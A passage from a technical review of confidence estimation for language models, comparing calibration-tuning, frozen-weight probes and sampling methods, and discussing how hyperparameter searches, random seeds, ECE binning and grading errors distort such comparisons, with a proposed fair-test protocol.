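| Qwen2.5 14B | Open | 0.094 | 0.067 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
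| Mistral Small 24B | Open | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open | 0.229 | 0.087 | 0.563 | 0.664 |

CCPS also had a large lead on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, with ECEs of 0.042 to 0.046 against 0.178 to 0.380.

The gap is much smaller on open answers, where calibration-tuning had the better AUROC for two of the four models. Neither method was very informative there. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have produced a Brier score of about 0.21 for the Llama model and 0.25 for the other three. CCPS scored 0.202, 0.225, 0.208 and 0.233, in the order of the table.

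Calibration-tuning's worst result, an ECE of 0.452 for Qwen2.5 32B, looks like a failed training run. The untrained model's P(True) scored almost the same, with an ECE of 0.440 and an AUROC of 0.521. In all three tests, the tuned model's AUROC was slightly lower than the untrained model's. Training should at least have taught the model how often it is right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.84, the share of correct answers in its training data, its average ECE over the 57 subjects would have been at most about 0.11.

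The learning rate is one possible reason calibration-tuning did worse on the 32-billion-parameter model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 0.0001 for every method and model, a value Kapoor and colleagues had used for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. A rate that suits one method can be far too high or too low for another, so we can't tell from this experiment whether calibration-tuning works less well on the larger model or needed different settings. On the other three models, CCPS still leads by 14 to 27 AUROC points on multiple-choice questions.

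The ordinary probes did even worse. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained SAPLMA on three different layers of each model, and its AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.506 in all 36 combinations of layer, model and test. Such probes did much better in other experiments, including Khanmohammadi's later tests with images, so these were probably badly trained too. The results therefore favour CCPS but are weak evidence about frozen-weight methods in general.

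Khanmohammadi and colleagues also didn't test an important baseline for multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter alone. It requires no extra computation and ranked answers fairly well in the tests by Kapoor and colleagues. CCPS uses this probability as one of its features, so some of its lead over calibration-tuning may come from the letter probability rather than from the pushes to the hidden state. The results for LitCab, which learns a correction to the model's logits and then uses the answer's token probabilities, also suggest this. On multiple-choice questions, LitCab's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.771, the same as for CCPS.

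LitCab's scores for the Qwen models appear to contain an error. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of ECE, because an average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen2.5 32B on multiple-choice questions, LitCab's reported ECE is 0.432, so the Brier score should be at least 0.187, but the reported score is 0.159. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two were calculated from different confidence values.

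### Self-consistency matches an adapter on short factual questions

The CCPS tests didn't include sampling. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) compared sampling with LoRA adapters on TriviaQA and Jeopardy quiz-show questions, using base models saved at several points during their original training. For each dataset, they trained the adapters on about 5,000 questions to state a confidence from 0 to 9, and used about 5,000 others for testing.

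This version of self-consistency replaced random sampling with beam search, which looks for the ten most probable answers. It then grouped answers with the same meaning and added up the probabilities in each group. The group with the highest total gave the model's answer, and that total was the model's confidence.

When the adapters had trained on the same versions of the models that they were tested on, the AUROCs were:

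| Dataset | Method | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Self-consistency | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| TriviaQA | Adapter | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| Jeopardy | Self-consistency | 0.873 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Jeopardy | Adapter | 0.888 | 0.890 | 0.894 |

The largest difference is 0.015, and these adapters had an advantage over ordinary calibration-tuning because each was trained on several versions of its model at once. With a separate adapter for each version, the TriviaQA results were 0.884, 0.901 and 0.892, so self-consistency tied for one model and won for another. All these figures are averages over three training runs.

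Agreement among answers ranked so well here and so poorly for Kapoor and colleagues probably in part because the questions differed. TriviaQA answers are mostly names or short phrases, which are easy to group. Many MMLU questions were written to be answered from a list of options, and without the list they can be vague or have several acceptable answers. CCPS's AUROC also fell by 8 to 16 points when the options were removed, so open MMLU seems to be hard for very different kinds of estimator.

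The methods and models differed as well. Beam search uses the probabilities of the most likely answers, while ten random samples can miss some of those answers. Wang and colleagues tested only base models, whose probabilities are often better calibrated than those of post-trained models. Half of the models Kapoor and colleagues tested were chat versions. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

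The near tie applies only to ranking across a whole dataset. On questions that one version of a model got right and another got wrong, the adapters were better at identifying which version was right.

### Changing the correction or the model changes the winner

Training-free methods do better with a suitable correction. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares verbalized confidence, P(True), agreement among responses and linear probes. Fitting isotonic regression to verbalized confidence and P(True), using the same training sets as the probes, improved both methods. Verbalized confidence then gave the best results for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while the probe was generally best for the other two models.

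The fitted map also makes the comparison fairer. A probe learns the model's accuracy from labels, while a raw stated confidence is produced without them. If neither is corrected, a difference in ECE between the two mostly reflects the benefit of having labels.

Remapping stated confidence can't help if the model states the same confidence for nearly every answer. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. On questions where their stated confidence ranked answers hardly better than chance, linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. Tests on small models are therefore likely to favour probes, but this may not hold for models that vary their stated confidence.

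Probes can also do very well when they are trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a logistic regression on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.868. A probe on attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, reached 0.867. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.828 for a sampling method.

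That five-point lead is weak evidence that the probe is better than sampling, because the sampling figure comes from a different paper. The attention study calls such comparisons loose, since the models and test procedures differ. Wang and colleagues used self-consistency, another version of sampling, on different models and got 0.884 to 0.903 on TriviaQA. Compared with those scores, the probe would look slightly worse.

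Comparisons between probes have similar problems. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) points out that new probe methods often change the features, training data, prompts, classifier and tests at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement.

Li and colleagues' ablation of ConfTuner avoids much of this, because it varied only which part of the model was trained. The adapter's AUROC was just two points higher than the better linear layer's on the frozen model. That gap is far smaller than CCPS's lead on multiple-choice questions, and it is probably a better guide to how much changing the weights helps, at least for models of about that size.

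### Reasoning models reach a ceiling, but without a tuned competitor

Reasoning models make the comparison harder because a response can run to thousands of tokens. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, January 2026) presents the largest test so far, the Reasoning Model Confidence estimation Benchmark (RMCB). RMCB contains 347,496 responses from six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The estimators were trained on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested on about 52,000 questions from six others, covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning.

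Most of the estimators divide the response into chunks wherever the wording suggests a new step, such as a self-correction. They then use the model's hidden state for each chunk. The main results, averaged over models and datasets, were:

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| Probe on single chunks | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 |
| Token-probability statistics for all chunks | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
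| Convolutional network on all chunks' hidden states | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.222 |
| Graph network, chunks linked in order | 0.659 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| Graph network, each chunk linked to all later ones | 0.656 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| Text encoder | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| Text encoder with chunk structure | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |

Using all the chunks helped, but more complex networks barely improved results. The methods based on hidden states reached an AUROC of at most about 0.66, even though each trainable method had up to 100 attempts at finding good settings. The text encoder, a separate model that reads only the written response, did slightly better. As with the sentence embeddings in the 2024 experiment, a classifier without access to the model's internals at least matched the classifiers with access. One hidden state per chunk may leave out too much of what the model computed.

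The averages give little support for the persistent trade-off between AUROC and ECE that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe. The text encoder with chunk structure has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below the highest. Verbalized confidence is among the worst on both measures.

In preliminary experiments, choosing settings for AUROC alone often produced poor calibration, so they chose settings by a weighted sum, with 60% of the weight on AUROC and 40% on ECE. They could instead have chosen the settings with the best ranking and then fitted a recalibration map, but the map might not fit the test questions because those come from different datasets.

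RMCB can't show whether calibration-tuning would exceed this ceiling, because it covers only estimators applied after a response is complete and keeps its six reasoning models frozen. Khanmohammadi and colleagues present this as the scope of the study and don't argue that tuning would fail. They left out self-consistency because it requires generating several long responses to every question. The largest test on reasoning models therefore omits both of the methods that tied on short factual questions.

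## How do hyperparameter search and random seeds distort the comparison?

Each trainable estimator in RMCB got up to 100 hyperparameter trials. Calibration-tuning usually gets far fewer, because each trial means training a large model again. A comparison can therefore favour whichever method needs less compute to tune, or whichever one researchers spent more time on, even if the two are equally good. Random seeds can also distort the comparison, because two runs with the same settings but different seeds can give quite different results.

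### What would an equal search cost?

BICR, the probe trained with blacked-out images, allows a large hyperparameter search because it trains on stored hidden states, so the large model doesn't have to run again for each trial. *Grounded or Guessing?* describes 50 trials for each combination of five seeds and five vision-language models, or 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 fits per method, some of which the search program stopped early because they looked unpromising.

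Kapoor and colleagues report that one calibration-tuning run takes 1 to 3 GPU-days. At that rate, the 1,250 runs in BICR's protocol would take 1,250 to 3,750 GPU-days. This is only an illustration, and calibration-tuning can take much less compute. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a run of a method called CALM takes about two hours on one A100 GPU, so 1,250 runs would take about 104 GPU-days, which is still a lot for one method in one paper.

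Even the BICR experiments included a hyperparameter search for only two methods, BICR and the plain probe. The other trained methods kept their published settings. One of them, CCPS, reached an AUROC of 0.73 with LLaVA-NeXT 13B but only 0.45, worse than chance, with Qwen3-VL 8B. Its developers had tuned it for text models and warned that it might need retuning for other models, so this result is weak evidence about how well CCPS can work with images.

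### How much does trying more settings help?

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the AUROC of each varies normally across settings with a standard deviation of 0.02. Trying one random setting gives an average result. Trying 50 and keeping the best gives an expected result 2.25 standard deviations above the average, which is a lead of 0.045 for no reason except the larger search. In general, the expected best of $n$ settings is

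$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{i \le n} X_i\Bigr] = \mu + m_n\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $m_n$ takes these values:

| Settings tried | 1 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_n$ | 0 | 1.03 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The first few trials matter most. Published settings are usually better than randomly drawn ones, so the real advantage over an untuned method is probably smaller than 0.045.

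Unequal hyperparameter searches have misled researchers. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) cites RoBERTa, a language model that beat its predecessor BERT partly because RoBERTa's developers had a larger tuning budget.

LoRA adapters are a more relevant case, since most calibration-tuning uses them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares ordinary LoRA with proposed improvements to it over a range of learning rates. At a rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA got 64.1% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and ordinary LoRA got 52.8%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times as large, so it can learn at rates that are too low for ordinary LoRA. But when each method used its best rate, ordinary LoRA beat most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites a separate study in which ordinary LoRA also matched or beat most variants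 once its learning rate was well chosen.

These results make it more plausible that the single learning rate in the CCPS tests hurt calibration-tuning.

### Unequal searches in the CALM experiments

CALM gives each vocabulary token its own temperature and logit shift. It trains the model on ordinary answers while adjusting these parameters to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which counteracts overconfidence. In their main test, Jin and colleagues trained on general instructions and measured ECE on multiple-choice questions.

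CALM was tuned over 12 combinations of learning rates. A simpler method, which adds a fixed entropy penalty to the loss, was tuned over four combinations that included only two penalty weights. Results from two weights can't establish the paper's conclusion that no fixed weight can match CALM.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) got only one setting in the multiple-choice tests. CFT and its regularized version, RCFT, had done well on the same four models in the earlier experiments by Xiao and colleagues. The ECEs after training and testing on multiple-choice questions were:

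| Model | CFT, earlier tests | RCFT, earlier tests | CFT, CALM tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.239 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.237 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.245 |

The questions and the training procedure differ somewhat, so the untuned setting may not explain the whole gap. But four of CALM's five developers also worked on CFT, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain it either. Evidently, methods with the same name can produce a well-calibrated model in one paper and a badly calibrated one in another.

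In a later test on open-ended questions, Jin and colleagues tried three weights for CFT's calibration term. Choosing the best weight for each model lowered CFT's average ECE from 0.133 to 0.111. CALM's was still lower, at 0.067, but they kept CFT's learning rate fixed.

### Real improvement or luck?

A setting can win a search because it is better or because it happened to suit the validation questions. Write the validation score of setting $i$ as $q_i + e_i$, where $q_i$ is its true quality and $e_i$ is chance. If both vary normally, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the winner's expected lead over the average setting is

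$$\underbrace{m_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}_{\text{on the validation set}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{m_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}}_{\text{on new questions}}$$

If both standard deviations are 0.02, the best of 50 settings leads by 0.064 on the validation set and by 0.032 on new questions. Half the apparent gain was luck. A chance error of 0.02 is realistic for an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 500 questions, of which the model gets 70% right. With 5,000 questions, the error falls to about 0.007, and 89% of the gain is real. (The share is higher still in practice, because all the settings face the same questions and part of the error affects them equally.)

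A separate test set removes the luck from the reported score, but the other 0.032 remains because it is a real improvement. The competing method might also have achieved it with 50 trials.

CALM's scores may not be free of this luck. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original model's accuracy. They don't say which questions they used to choose them, and the ECEs they list for the chosen settings are identical to the test results. They also didn't apply the accuracy limit to every method. The entropy penalty, for instance, left Mistral with 74% of its original accuracy.

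One remedy is to report how the best result depends on the number of settings tried. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed doing this for validation scores, and showed that a single random search is enough. After a search with $B$ trials, one can average the best score over every possible subset of $n$ trials. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the average is

$$\hat{v}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, x_{(i)}$$

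If five trials give AUROCs of 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.73, the expected best is 0.68 for one trial, 0.711 for two and 0.73 for all five. A competing method that scored 0.70 in its only trial is fairly compared with 0.68, so it is ahead. A curve estimated from five trials is very rough, though, so *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands, which show whether two curves differ by more than chance.

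### How many seeds are enough?

In fine-tuning, the random seed sets the initial values of new weights and the order of the training examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning is expensive.

The choice of random seed can have a large effect. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on standard language-understanding tasks. On the most sensitive task, accuracy had a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. No seed, including the popular 42, was consistently best. With this variation, reporting only the best of five seeds would overstate average accuracy by about 5 points.

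If results vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the average of $k$ runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$. The difference between two methods with $k$ runs each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$k \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

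runs, which gives these numbers:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 16 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because nobody knows $s$ in advance and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the measured value. If the competing method, such as P(True), has no random component, half as many runs of the trained method are enough.

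The error bars in Kapoor and colleagues' main results show variation among base models, not among seeds, so they don't measure how much retraining would change any one model's result.

Jin and colleagues did repeat CALM's main test with three seeds, using the settings they had already chosen:

| Model | ECE before training | ECE, published run | ECE, mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
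| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.085 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.149 | 0.121 |

The improvements for Vicuna and OLMo are small but well above the variation between seeds. The improvements for Llama and Mistral look much larger but are far less certain. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, which is ±0.21 for Llama and ±0.30 for Mistral, more than the improvement in both cases. If the published Llama run was one of the three, another run must have had an ECE of about 0.20, which is worse than before training.

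Jin and colleagues acknowledge this variation and advise caution about the two models. But they ran the extra seeds only for CALM, so the variation in the competing methods is unknown.

### CalVLA: a ranking that reversed

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) applies calibration-tuning to OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs tokens that represent movements. Godwin trained LoRA adapters to make the probabilities of these tokens higher in successful attempts at a task than in failed ones, then tested whether low probabilities predict failure. All attempts were simulated.

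He trained 18 models, with six weights for a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour and three seeds for each weight. The mean AUROCs on 50 validation attempts were:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.630 | 0.476 | 0.570 | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.566 |

The scores fall, rise and fall again as the penalty grows. A real effect would probably be smoother, so much of this variation is likely noise. The scores of the two best weights differed by 0.0004, and the smaller weight was chosen under a rule set in advance for such ties.

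On the validation attempts, the chosen models' AUROC was 0.070 higher than that of the original model's own confidence, with a 95% interval from −0.081 to 0.233. So after 18 training runs, the validation data didn't show whether the method worked. On 100 separate test attempts, the lead was 0.291, with an interval from 0.176 to 0.398. The lead grew partly because the original model's AUROC fell from about 0.56 on the validation attempts to 0.45 on the test ones.

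The comparison with frozen-weight probes reversed completely:

| Estimator | AUROC, validation | AUROC, test |
|---|---|---|
| CalVLA, mean of three seeds | 0.630 | 0.739 |
| Linear probe | 0.703 | 0.644 |
| Small network | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Small network, average over recent steps | 0.738 | 0.621 |

All three probes beat CalVLA on the validation attempts but lost to it on the test attempts. Using the validation attempts for testing would have led to a recommendation of probes instead.

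Godwin kept the test results sealed until he had chosen the models, and he calls the comparison with the linear probe unresolved. CalVLA leads the probe by 0.096 in AUROC, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.202. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval comes from resampling the test attempts and doesn't include variation between seeds. The three seeds had AUROCs of 0.710, 0.713 and 0.795, and adding their standard error of 0.028 widens the interval to roughly −0.02 to 0.22.

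The adapters also changed how the robot acted. Its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, whereas a probe leaves it at 58%. With three seeds and 100 attempts, the drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters more than a small gain in AUROC.

### More runs are not always more evidence

The BICR comparison has 25 final runs per method, five for each of five vision-language models. Runs on the same model share training and test questions, so they show how much the seed matters but not whether the result would hold for another model. *Grounded or Guessing?* therefore also includes a test that treats each model as a single observation. The test repeatedly draws five models at random with replacement and recomputes the average difference between methods.

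The $p < 0.001$ that this test gives for the effect of the blank-image loss on AUROC is too low. The loss improved AUROC for all five models, so every random draw also shows an improvement. An exact test on five paired observations cannot give a two-sided p-value below $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, because all five differences would have the same sign that often by chance.

BICR trained with only the logarithmic score should be the same method as the plain probe, yet their average AUROCs were 75.3% and 76.6%, each over 25 runs. Differences in how the settings were found could explain this gap, or the search itself may be noisy. Full BICR leads the lower result by 3.4 points and the higher one by 2.1.

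With Qwen3-VL 8B, BICR had an AUROC of 0.80 when its blank images were black, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when they were white, noisy, blurred or scrambled. The plain probe, which uses no blank image, reached 0.77. The hyperparameter search could set the weight of the blank-image loss close to zero, so a poor choice of image should not have put BICR far below the plain probe. The drop from 0.80 seems more likely to come from a difference between the original runs and the later ones than from the choice of image.

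### Which checkpoint, how many bins, whose grades?

Training produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, and researchers have to choose one. The BICR experiments used RMCB's rule, which weights AUROC by 0.6 and 1 − ECE by 0.4. A checkpoint with an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10 scores 0.840, and one with 0.77 and 0.05 scores 0.842, so the second is chosen even though the first would be chosen on AUROC alone. If the user plans to fit a recalibration map afterwards, the first is probably the better choice because it ranks answers better. Choosing by ECE alone is riskier because it can favour a checkpoint that gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

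ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of the answers have a confidence of 0.499 and are all correct, and the other half have a confidence of 0.501 and are all wrong. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.501. With five, both groups fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 and ECE is 0.

Real data are less extreme, but the problem remains. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins that minimizes the bias grows with the sample size. Using too few bins hides errors that cancel out, while using too many leaves only a few answers in each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) shows the second effect with nine answers, where going from five bins to ten leaves half of the bins empty.

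Bins with equal numbers of answers usually have less bias than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias for both kinds and the number of bins that minimizes it. But no binning rule solves the problem in general. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate squared ECE without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence. The problem is milder when an estimator uses only a few values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 9, because each value can have its own bin.

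Chance also keeps the measured ECE above zero. If $N$ answers are split into $M$ equally filled bins and their confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated estimator has an expected ECE of about $0.31\sqrt{M/N}$. With ten bins, that is 0.057 for 300 answers and 0.022 for 2,000. Jin and colleagues used 300 questions for their open-ended tests, where Llama had an ECE of 0.051 before training and 0.049 with CALM. Assuming around ten bins, both values are close to what a perfectly calibrated estimator would get on this test.

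The order of averaging also affects ECE. BICR's ECE is 7.1% when it is calculated for each vision-language model and then averaged, but 5.6% when all the models' answers go into the same bins. In shared bins, one model's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence.

SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, replaces the bins with a weighted average over answers with similar confidence. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, it is close to zero, which makes sense because changing every confidence to 0.5 would fix the calibration. A related measure, the smooth calibration error, looks for the largest average error that a slowly changing function $w$ can detect:

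$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(c)\,(y - c)\bigr]$$

Here $w$ stays between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than $c$ does. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) relates it to ECE for cases in which accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, at a rate of at most $L$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{smCE} \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \bigl(1 + 2\sqrt{2(1+L)}\bigr)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$$

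The upper limit is loose. With $L = 1$ and a smooth error of 0.005, it guarantees only that ECE is at most 0.5. Smooth measures are more stable than binned ECE, but researchers can't convert one into the other, and neither measures discrimination.

Grading errors affect discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right, an estimator has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the grader mislabels a random 5% of answers. About 11% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.76.

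Graders' accuracy also varies by subject. Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy estimates were closer to human grading than GPT-3.5 Turbo's on average, but in philosophy GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo by only 2.3. The BICR grader, GPT-5 mini, was more reliable and was too strict as often as too lenient.

The comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same grader, because only a trained estimator can learn the grader's biases.

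### Hidden settings in training-free methods

Training-free methods also involve many choices. Self-consistency needs a sampling temperature, a number of samples and a rule for deciding which answers match. P(True) and verbalized confidence depend on the wording of the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues slightly changed a published prompt because this produced more replies in the right format. They also tried several prompting strategies and found none that was consistently best.

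Five prompts, four temperatures and three sample sizes already make 60 combinations. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) shows how large these searches can become, although its training-free method generates text rather than estimating confidence. It searched 72 combinations of three hyperparameters on two of its four tasks and used one fixed combination on the other two.

Tuning an estimator's prompt or temperature on graded examples gives it an advantage over methods with default settings, as tuning the dropout rate did for Monte Carlo dropout. Just as often, the comparison favors the trained method, as when a probe tuned over 50 trials is compared with a training-free baseline that uses one arbitrary prompt and temperature.

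Searching these settings often takes little compute. One set of 20 samples can also supply the results for 5 and 10 samples, and a new matching rule needs no new samples. Only a new prompt or temperature requires running the model again.

### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test of calibration-tuning, probes and training-free methods could work like this:

1. Generate each model's answers once and have every method score the same answers. If calibration-tuning changes the answers, report the change in accuracy separately.
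2. Divide the questions into four sets, for training, choosing settings, fitting recalibration maps and testing. Have people check a few hundred of the automatic grades.
3. Give every method 20 settings, including its published default. For training-free methods, these are prompts, temperatures and sample sizes.
4. Choose settings and checkpoints by the Brier score after fitting the same kind of recalibration map for every method.
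5. Train the chosen setting again with at least five new seeds, and add more if the results vary too much to detect the gap that matters. Report the average, never the best run.
6. Report the Brier score, AUROC and ECE for each model, with and without the recalibration map. State the binning rule and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated estimator would get on a test of that size.
7. Compute confidence intervals by resampling both the test questions and the training runs.
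8. Write down all these choices before looking at the test results.

This takes 25 fits per method and model, compared with 250 in BICR's protocol. For five models, calibration-tuning would need 125 to 375 GPU-days based on the compute Kapoor and colleagues report, or about 10 based on CALM's. Trying 20 settings instead of 50 lowers the expected best result by only 0.38 standard deviations.

Trying 20 settings takes much more compute for some methods than for others. A user with a fixed amount of compute could try thousands of probe settings in the time it takes to train one adapter, and would likely do so. But giving every method equal GPU-hours would leave calibration-tuning with a single trial. Neither rule is clearly right, so it's better to report the expected best result for each number of trials, along with the GPU-hours each trial takes. Readers can then look up the result for the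 compute they have.

The range of settings also matters, because someone who doesn't know a method well may waste most of the 20 trials on learning rates that an expert would rule out. Asking each method's developers to propose the range would help, though they have an interest in the outcome.

Tuning every method can hide a real advantage, because many users never tune anything. LoRA-GA's lead at low learning rates is useful to someone who can't run a search, even if ordinary LoRA scores higher when both are tuned. Researchers can show this kind of robustness by reporting results for a single trial and for the published default, not only the best of 20 trials.

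Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because it generates new answers throughout training, and 25 runs per model may take too much compute. A smaller test with one model, five settings and three seeds would still be better than a single run of each method, but it could only detect large differences.

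## Does a trained estimator survive new tasks and new model versions?

Even a fair test covers only one set of questions and one version of a model. People ask about new subjects, operators may want to use the same estimator on a second model's answers, and developers replace models with updated versions. An estimator can work after one of these changes and fail after another, so each change needs its own test.

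### New subjects and question formats

The adapters that Kapoor and colleagues trained transferred well to new subjects and question formats. The training data contained almost no social science, but the adapters did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. Adapters trained on multiple-choice questions did almost as well on open-ended ones as adapters trained on that format, and the reverse was also true. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder, and the probe on the frozen final layer failed to transfer in that direction. An adapter trained only on multiple-choice questions still outperformed a probe trained on open-ended ones.

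Another test used SelfAware, a dataset that includes questions with no known answer. The adapters gave these questions lower confidence than the untuned models' P(True) did and stayed calibrated on the answerable ones.

Programming was a more severe test, because the training data contained no code. On 62 easy problems from LiveCodeBench, the results were:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, tuned | ECE, P(True) | ECE, tuned |
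|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Tuning improved the ranking for all three models but the calibration for only one. Only 21% of the tuned Mistral Instruct's programs worked, yet its average confidence was 0.77 if it was overconfident throughout. The AUROCs are rough estimates, especially for Llama, which solved just two problems.

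Reinforcement learning shows a similar loss of calibration. Damani and colleagues tested the models they had trained with RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer, on datasets outside the training domain. The HotpotQA models faced six such datasets and the mathematics models five:

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA-trained | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, maths-trained | AUROC | ECE |
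|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Correctness-only reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR has the best AUROC and ECE in both halves of the table, but most of its calibration did not transfer. The version trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset, much lower than on the new ones. The maths-trained version had a Brier score of 0.28 on the new datasets, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error outside the training domain is often high in absolute terms.

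They suggest three reasons why RLCR transferred better than the classifier. The model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, it has to keep adjusting that confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence. They tested only the first. Telling the HotpotQA-trained model to skip its written analysis raised its ECE on the new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26, so the analysis explains only a small part of RLCR's lead over the correctness-only model.

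A warm-up on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 lowered the maths-trained model's ECE on new datasets from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the base model's.

### Recalibration maps on new data

A recalibration map may not transfer easily, even though it has few parameters, because those parameters describe how overconfident a model is on particular questions. Suppose the chosen answer's logit is 2 higher than the alternative's, giving a confidence of 0.88. The best temperature is 1 in a subject where 88% of such answers are right, but about 4.9 in a subject where only 60% are.

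Jin and colleagues measured ECE on multiple-choice questions with temperatures fitted either on the same kind of questions or on data from a different domain:

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from a different domain | Temperature from the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
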